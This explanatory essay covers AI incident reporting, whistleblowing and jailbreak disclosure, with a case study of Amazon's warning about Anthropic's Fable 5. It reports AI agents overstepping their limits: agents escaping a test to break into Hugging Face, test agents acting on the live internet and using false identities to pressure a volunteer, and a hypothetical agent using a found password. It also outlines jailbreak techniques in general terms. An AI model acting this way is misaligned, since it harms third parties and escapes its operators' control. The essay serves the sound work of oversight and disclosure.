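# Whistleblowing and incident reporting between AI companies, cloud providers and government

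## Who finds dangerous model behaviour and whom they can tell

Incident reporting and whistleblowing carry information about a danger from the people who have it to the people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long had reporting systems, but the AI industry is only starting to build them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that can do many kinds of work. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share one narrow definition of what a company must report.

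Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out computing power and often sell access to other companies' models. Many customers now use models as agents, which browse the web, run code or send email with little supervision. Any of these companies, or a firm that has never dealt with them, can find evidence that a model is dangerous, but the company that finds it often cannot fix the problem.

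### Defects and accidents

A capability finding is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Suppose a tester asks a new model to examine the software that runs a town's water pumps, and the model produces a working attack within an hour. The tester didn't trick the model into producing the attack and didn't attack any system.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Suppose the developer of the water-pump model trains it to refuse such requests, and a customer then discovers that it complies if the request is presented as a dozen innocent-looking programming exercises. The developer already knew about the dangerous skill, so what the customer has discovered is a way around the refusal.

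A control incident is an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. For example, a company's agent repairing a scheduling program inside a closed test network might come across a supplier's password in an old file and, without being told to, log in to the supplier's server and copy data that would help with the repair. US agencies adopted a similar official definition in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition does not cover an agent that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions.

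The water-pump attack and the programming-exercise trick resemble product defects. Each is a lasting property of the model, present in every copy before it hurts anybody, and other people can usually reproduce it from a description. The maker is the obvious one to tell, and there is a case for not publishing until the maker has a fix, because publication also informs attackers.

The scheduling agent's raid is more like an accident. It happened to a particular supplier at a particular time, and it might not happen again if the agent repeated the same task. Investigators need the logs, which the operator holds, and the supplier needs to be told immediately, even if nobody has a fix.

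The comparison is imperfect. A capability is an odd kind of defect, because a water utility might pay for a model's ability to break into pump software so that it can find security holes before criminals do. A control incident also usually points to a defect, because whatever led one copy of the agent to use the password is probably present in the other copies.

Official categories do not match these distinctions exactly either. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a workshop presentation for the US standards agency NIST, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. A jailbreak would probably count as an attack, and a control incident that did damage would probably count as a malfunction. A capability finding fits neither category, because nothing has happened yet.

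An incident is any event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when the scheduling agent writes the supplier's password into its plan but an engineer stops the run before the agent logs in. Usage varies. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, whereas Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use the word only for real-world events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Two databases of "incidents" may therefore contain quite different kinds of events.

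### Who learns first

A developer's own staff see more dangerous model behaviour than anyone else, because they work with models before release, can read the record of what an agent did, and sometimes run tests with the safeguards off. OpenAI was running such a test in July 2026 when its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) predicts that the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell may widen, which would leave even more of the evidence with employees. Employees can report what they find to a manager or safety team or, at greater risk to themselves, to a regulator or journalist.

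Outside testers are academics, security researchers and specialist firms. Many have no more access than an ordinary customer. They can prove that a behaviour is real by repeating it, but they can't see how often other people encounter it. Testers can report to the developer, a public incident database, or a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that many AI researchers didn't know about the existing ones, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a tester whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to file five reports.

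A cloud provider knows who rents its machines and how heavily they use them, and it can test the models it sells. Contracts and the technical set-up determine how much of its customers' prompts it can read. Its natural first contact is the developer, which is also its business partner. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the sharing has begun among members, and the Forum is still exploring how to include governments. A provider that wants to alert officials has to use another channel, as Amazon's chief executive did in 2026 with a warning about Anthropic's model Fable 5.

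Customers see how a model behaves on real work and data, in settings the developer may never have tried. They often don't know exactly what they are using. The same model may reach them through a website, a direct connection to the developer's servers or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the version and the access channel before they can fix anything. A customer can contact the developer or the seller, usually through customer support, but CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises companies to keep flaw reports out of support channels, where staff may overlook or accidentally reveal them.

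The owner of a system that an agent has entered may have no connection with the agent's developer. The owner can see traces in its own logs but not the agent's instructions, and it may not know whose agent it was. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company promised to contact any partners or customers whose data the intrusion had affected, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own.

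Government laboratories also test advanced models, sometimes with safeguards removed. In the United States this is done by a centre in the Commerce Department called CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The British equivalent is the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed odd data transfers during a test. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The team contained the problem within about an hour of noticing it. One agent had used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*; the volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. AISI published its account on 4 August. A government laboratory can report what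 it finds to developers, other agencies and the public, and in this case AISI was reporting on agents it had been running itself.

### Ways of passing a finding on

Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it, for example from an engineer to the head of safety and then to the board. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers define the steps in advance and rehearse them. Ad hoc escalation happens through personal contact or a chance conversation, with no agreed recipient or procedure. It can be very quick, but it favours people who know someone powerful and may leave no written record.

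Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. The finder tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes after an agreed time or once there is a fix. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lays out a process that covers AI. The agency collects reports, analyses them with the maker, coordinates a repair, gives users time to install it and then publishes. If the maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. The method suits jailbreaks well enough, but it could do damage in a control incident, because a period of silence might leave the owner of a system the model has entered exposed.

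A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation they work or worked for. An engineer who tells a regulator that her employer skipped its safety tests is a whistleblower, even if no incident followed, but an outside academic who publishes a jailbreak is not. Formal incident reports normally come from companies, so whistleblowing matters most when a company has decided not to send one.

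### Duty, permission and protection

Someone has a duty to report when a law or contract requires them to report a defined event. They have permission when nothing forbids the report. Protection limits what others may do to them afterwards.

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. However, the duty to report falls on the developer, while the protection covers individuals. An employee may therefore be protected from dismissal for speaking up without being required to do so, and a developer that has to report an event may still be sued over it.

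Outside testers often get permission and protection together through a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the reporter in stated ways. CISA offers companies model wording in which the company treats the research as authorised and promises not to sue. This covers only research that makes a good-faith effort to follow the company's policy. It can't stop a third party from suing, and if one does, the company promises only to make known that it authorised the research.

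A government can also call reporting a duty without making it legally binding. In autumn 2026 a White House task force described reporting AI security incidents as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, found no mention of how officials would check that companies comply or punish those that don't.

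It is disputed whether more reporting duties would bring in more information. Wei and Heim point out that companies will hesitate to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them, so systems meant for learning and systems meant for accountability tend to need opposite designs. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that would bear the duties, likewise warns that firms will share less if sharing triggers a legal obligation. Arnold and Llerena instead see a problem with voluntary reporting, because a company that discloses attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. Both effects are plausible, but they apply to different kinds of information. A mandate makes most sense for serious events that a company would rather hide, while near misses and half-understood warnings are easier to collect from people who don't fear a penalty.

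The main routes, as of December 2026, are these:

| From | To | Formal or informal | Required or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Manager or safety team | Either | Usually voluntary |
| Employee | Regulator | Formal | Voluntary; some laws protect the employee |
| Employee | Press or public | Informal | Voluntary |
| Outside tester | Developer | Formal (web form, bounty scheme) or informal (email) | Voluntary |
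| Outside tester | CISA or another coordinator | Formal | Voluntary |
| Customer | Developer or cloud provider | Usually customer support | Voluntary unless a contract applies |
| Cloud provider | Developer | Formal among Forum members, otherwise informal | Voluntary |
| Cloud provider | Government | Informal in the Amazon case | Voluntary in the Amazon case |
| Developer | State or EU regulator | Formal | Required for events within the legal definition |
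| Developer | US federal agencies | Formal | Voluntary for most control incidents; other laws may apply |
| Developer | Owner of an entered system | Direct contact | Federal guidance recommends it; other laws may require it |
| Owner of an entered system | Police, agencies, public | Either | Voluntary unless a security or privacy law applies |
| Government laboratory | Developer, other agencies, public | Either | Depends on its agreements and policies |

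Any of these routes may be in regular use, or reports sent through it may go unread. To find out which, readers need to know who receives the reports, who checks them, how quickly they are handled and what the reporter risks.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government body receiving reports needs enough security to keep them secret, enough expertise to understand them, the authority and resources to act, and independence. A developer has the expertise to check a report about its own model but is hardly independent. A state agency may have legal authority, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that states will often have the resources or expertise to deal with threats to national security.

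Notification lag is the time until a given party hears of an event, measured from either the event or its detection. One incident can therefore have a short lag for officials and a long one for the victim. CISA suggests acknowledging a researcher's report within two or three business days. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have finished investigating by then. Sending a brief notice first and a full account later would meet much of that objection. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where reporting would get in the way of containment.

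The risk to the reporter varies most. An employee may face retaliation, such as dismissal. A tester may face a claim under anti-hacking law, and CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* acknowledges that some researchers stay silent for fear of legal reprisal. A developer risks fines and bad publicity. A cloud provider that goes to the government risks damaging a business relationship. If it trains competing models, as Amazon does, officials also have to consider whether it has a commercial motive.

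## How Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House

Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and trains competing models. It has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the Trump administration about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released to the public that week. By the following night, Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, were offline worldwide.

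Both models grew out of Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes Mythos as able to find unknown security holes in software and combine them into complete attacks on its own. Anthropic therefore first gave it to only 12 American technology and finance companies, including Amazon, so they could fix their software before criminals got similar tools. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and soon added about 40 more American firms.

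### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing members. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic tuned them to block many harmless requests too, so that anyone who bypassed them at one point would probably reach only harmless content.

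Anthropic had told government officials the planned release date several times and they hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

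Within two days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune three days before them, could not establish when Amazon did so or why it was testing the safeguards.

On Thursday 11 June, Jassy had a prescheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. He brought up the jailbreak, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's leading models, not just Anthropic's. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan this version of events. Bessent had been leading the administration's response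 to Mythos, largely out of concern for the financial system, which helps explain why the officials sent Jassy to him.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. On Friday morning Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a White House official who said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and felt it had "proof".

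By Anthropic's account, the first demand came at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no further details, an Anthropic source told Axios. Over three calls that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

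At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that required government approval before any foreign national, in the United States or elsewhere, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone, although the letter did not bar American customers from using them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports, citing a US official, that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline entirely, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

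Bringing the models back took almost three weeks. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to the US official, Anthropic tried to show that it had already solved the problem, and CAISI and the NSA told it that the changes weren't good enough. The company then made further fixes. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

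### What the parties dispute

Most accounts of those two days rely on unnamed people close to one of the parties. It is unclear how Jassy's warning came about. Cai and Haslett quote a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan's sources, also familiar with Amazon, describe something closer to an accident. Amazon's public statement is consistent with both accounts. A spokesperson said governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

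The two versions could both be true if officials had asked Amazon for its general impressions of Fable 5 and Jassy mentioned the jailbreak when he next spoke to them by phone. If the government asked, it had time to specify the form of the answer and who should receive it. If Jassy volunteered the finding, however, officials were hearing a warning about Anthropic from Amazon, its investor and competitor. Both versions are also rather convenient for Amazon, since in neither did it set out to get Anthropic's product withdrawn.

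Accounts differ most sharply on whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on 13 June that officials had issued the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Business Recorder reported. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic initially held that the flaw was "not a real issue". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only the request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

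The dispute is partly about wording. Amodei did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked him to, and he told them he thought their concern was misplaced. Whether he also refused to fix the problem depends on whether anyone had described it to him well enough for him to fix it. A fix was hardly possible that afternoon anyway. Anthropic eventually trained a better classifier, but developing and agreeing on the changes took more than two weeks, so in practice officials were asking for withdrawal, whatever else they mentioned.

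Officials and Anthropic disagree even about how hard Amodei was to reach. Officials say Anthropic told them he was at a wellness retreat, which the company calls "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes, and that other executives were available in the meantime.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, say this damaged trust between Anthropic and the national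 security agencies. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the firm's access without any such threat.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the government made its decision of 12 June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, but officials could have acted on the suspicion without mentioning it. Wired's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos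 Controversy*, say that the dispute over SK Telecom came first and that Amazon's warning made existing worries worse.

The order also covered Mythos 5, which makes Wired's version more plausible. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners, so doubts about who those partners were would be a much better reason to withdraw it than a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

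The NSA may have made up its mind even earlier. According to the Washington Post, the agency was urging the administration to impose emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* takes this to mean that the order was mostly ready and that Amazon's findings were the final trigger. It also points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose anonymously sourced story makes Amazon's role look smaller. If the story is right, the NSA was not neutral when officials asked it for a second opinion on Amazon's findings, because it already wanted the controls.

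The administration has since denied that Jassy's call was decisive. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. That account leaves open whether any of the tests were finished before Lutnick sent the letter.

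### What later checks found

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tested on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak unlocked routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked out of caution, but none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

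Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. That includes Amazon and the government, and Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with both. No official has published a test that contradicts the result.

CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, and its researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. But the US official said CAISI had found the first changes inadequate. The most likely explanation is that CAISI was judging different things. Safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail to stop one particular technique, and officials wanted that failure fixed. CAISI's praise was also reported by Anthropic, and would carry more weight if the centre had published its own results.

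Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She has created vulnerability-reporting programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used some code with publicly known flaws and some in which they had planted new ones. In her view, Fable 5 had only done the ordinary work of a security team. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (Willison, 2026). Still, Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

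Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She was about half right. Anthropic made the fix the government wanted, a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. But it also says the classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one did.

On Sunday 14 June, security professionals published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and Kahn put the number at about 100 the next day. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good"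 at finding and exploiting flaws, as SC Media reports, and that taking them away hurt defenders while attackers could turn to other models.

Moussouris acknowledges that most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's paper. They could speak with authority about what other models can do and how defenders use them, but not about what Amazon had found. Stamos did comment on the finding, telling Axios that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He said Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could search a huge program such as the Linux kernel for every security flaw. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which is far more than Anthropic,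 Moussouris or Stamos has described.

An administration official gave Axios a better argument than the one Fox Business relayed, saying that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that a weaker model can find the same flaws, because the concern is what else Fable 5 might do once somebody gets past its safeguards. Amazon had shown within days of the release that this was possible. That would have been a good reason to test urgently for wider jailbreaks, but it is a weaker reason for withdrawing the model before doing so, given how many hours testers had already spent looking for one.

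### What the phone call did well and badly

Jassy's warning was an ad hoc escalation. Within about a day, the finding had reached the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the commerce secretary, who had the legal power to act on it. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, anyone with an Anthropic account might have been able to use Mythos's attack skills, and that speed would have been warranted. On Thursday night, the officials had little way of knowing whether the jailbreak was universal.

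Jassy also had no working reporting system to use. That spring Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a voluntary reporting system for advanced AI releases, saying that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The slimmer order he signed on 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show them models before release. The agencies could hardly have built it in ten days, and a framework for developers might not have helped a cloud provider report a problem with another company's released model. The Frontier Model Forum also had no agreed way to involve governments.

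CAISI, however, was a suitable recipient for the finding. It tests AI models, and Anthropic had been working with US government testers for nearly two years. The White House could have sent Jassy's researchers to CAISI on Thursday while he briefed Bessent. Instead the finding went to Bessent, the official who had taken the most interest in Mythos. He was well placed to get a meeting with the chief of staff, but the Treasury is not the right place to assess how serious a jailbreak is.

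Amazon had a written report and shared its findings with the administration, but Anthropic says the government gave it only "verbal evidence". Anthropic had seen a report by then. It sent a copy of the research to Moussouris, and its statement of 12 June refers to a report that it "believed" was the basis for the order. But it had to guess whether officials were referring to the same research. Giving Anthropic the document, or just its title and date, would have quickly settled the question.

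Anthropic and government officials had the same document and agreed that Amazon had got past a safeguard, but they had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic called this one narrow and minor, while officials regarded it as proof of a national security threat. Anthropic later admitted that the industry had no such standard, and it has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

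Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been useful to officials on Friday afternoon, and the company was already making a version of that argument by phone. But a 90-minute deadline left officials no time to check it by testing, and they had little reason to trust a company whose product was at stake.

Five other companies also called officials about Fable 5. They may have tested it themselves, or they may have heard about Amazon's result and passed on their concern, in which case six calls could have made a single finding sound much more alarming. Fox Business describes all six companies as having found the workaround, while Axios says only that they called. If each company had filed even a half-page note saying what it had tested and when, officials could have told whether it had found the workaround itself.

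Amazon's interests conflicted. As a shareholder it stood to lose from damage to Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, and as a cloud provider it lost a product that its customers wanted. As a developer of rival models it might have gained. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* notes that the order affected none of the competing models that Amazon sells through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. There is no good evidence that Jassy was trying to harm a competitor, and Amazon's $13 billion stake is a strong reason to doubt it. But someone making an informal call doesn't have to declare his interests, and officials who hear a warning from a company with so many interests at stake should want somebody else to repeat the test before they act.

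### What went wrong after the warning arrived

Better reporting would not have prevented everything that happened on 12 June. The government chose the order's legal instrument, deadline and scope, and could have chosen differently with the same information.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never written one as broad as this, which covered every foreign national in the world. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

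The order was also an odd fit for the problem, because it formally restricted only foreigners, while a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aims because it kept the models from allies just when they should be using them for cyber defence. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California noted that the order even barred Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. Defense One (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos as well.

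Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The government did not publish this letter or the reasons for it, so other developers couldn't tell whether a similar finding about their own models would bring the same response.

Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "this would have never happened". That may well be true, and switching Fable 5 off for a weekend would have hurt Anthropic far less than losing it for almost three weeks. But a developer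 that withdraws a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of an unexplained phone call can expect more such calls.

The faults in the warning and in the response made each other worse. Because the warning came without a severity rating or an independent test, officials who already distrusted Anthropic could assume the worst. The gaps in the warning would have mattered much less if the response had been slower and more limited, because CAISI could have spent a few days finding out what Amazon had and hadn't shown. But even a perfect written report might have changed little if the NSA already wanted the controls before the release.

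The response may also affect who reports in future. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Kessler seemed to draw the opposite lesson at the hearing, where he said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. That threat may persuade developers to show the government their models before release, but it gives them no reason to volunteer a jailbreak they discover afterwards. It also gives a cloud provider that has invested in a developer good reason to share its findings only with that developer.

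## Reporting a flaw to the developer and agreeing how serious it is

Amazon could report its jailbreak directly to Anthropic because the two companies were already business partners. A graduate student who finds a jailbreak usually has no such contact and must use whatever channel the developer offers.

### From submission to publication

A researcher who finds a jailbreak and follows the custom of coordinated disclosure sends the developer a report with the exact prompts, the model version and how often the jailbreak worked. The developer's staff try to reproduce it and then triage the report, which means deciding how serious the flaw is, who should deal with it and how soon. The researcher can publish the findings after engineers make a fix.

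Each of these steps is less definite with AI models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different tries, so reproducing a jailbreak gives a success rate rather than the yes or no usual for a software bug. The fix is often a classifier trained to recognise the jailbreak, as it was for Fable 5, and some attempts will still get past it. Publication is also awkward because prompts that no longer work on the repaired model may still work on a competitor's.

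Finders and developers tend to disagree during triage. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, and knows people at most of the big companies. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), developers listen to FAR.AI but still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

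### Which developers accept jailbreak reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these were the only two leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. A researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and judges assess her submission against criteria she can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid her from discussing a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. If the jailbreak also works on another company's model, it is unclear whether she may tell that company.

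Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. It started in early July 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive flaw reports. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also report it to other developers and publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, welcomed the programme as a sign that companies were taking jailbreaks more seriously, and noted that ChatGPT's general bug bounty still excluded jailbreaks.

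However, the Fable 5 programme doesn't pay. Anthropic itself has argued that without well-paid channels, a finder may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened this channel, and left the one for weapons closed, because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline over hacking. That seems likely, but secrecy is also easier to justify when a report may contain instructions for making a pathogen.

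Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a single answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They received no acknowledgement of their complaint. SpaceXAI gives an email address, to which Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

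The essay suggests that a company might not reply because a record showing it knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. There is no direct evidence that this is why SpaceXAI didn't answer, and an understaffed inbox would explain the silence equally well.

FAR.AI's own tests give some idea of what may be going unreported. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. It found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, at a cost of roughly $58 for a working one, and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278. It found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

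The two models that held up came from the two companies with reporting channels. The channels may not be why, since a company that spends heavily on safeguards will probably also spend something on hearing about their failures. The two models could still be broken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### What developers tell one another

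The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is meant to carry a finding from one developer to the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** concern unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and include information about the likely attackers and their methods.
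- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

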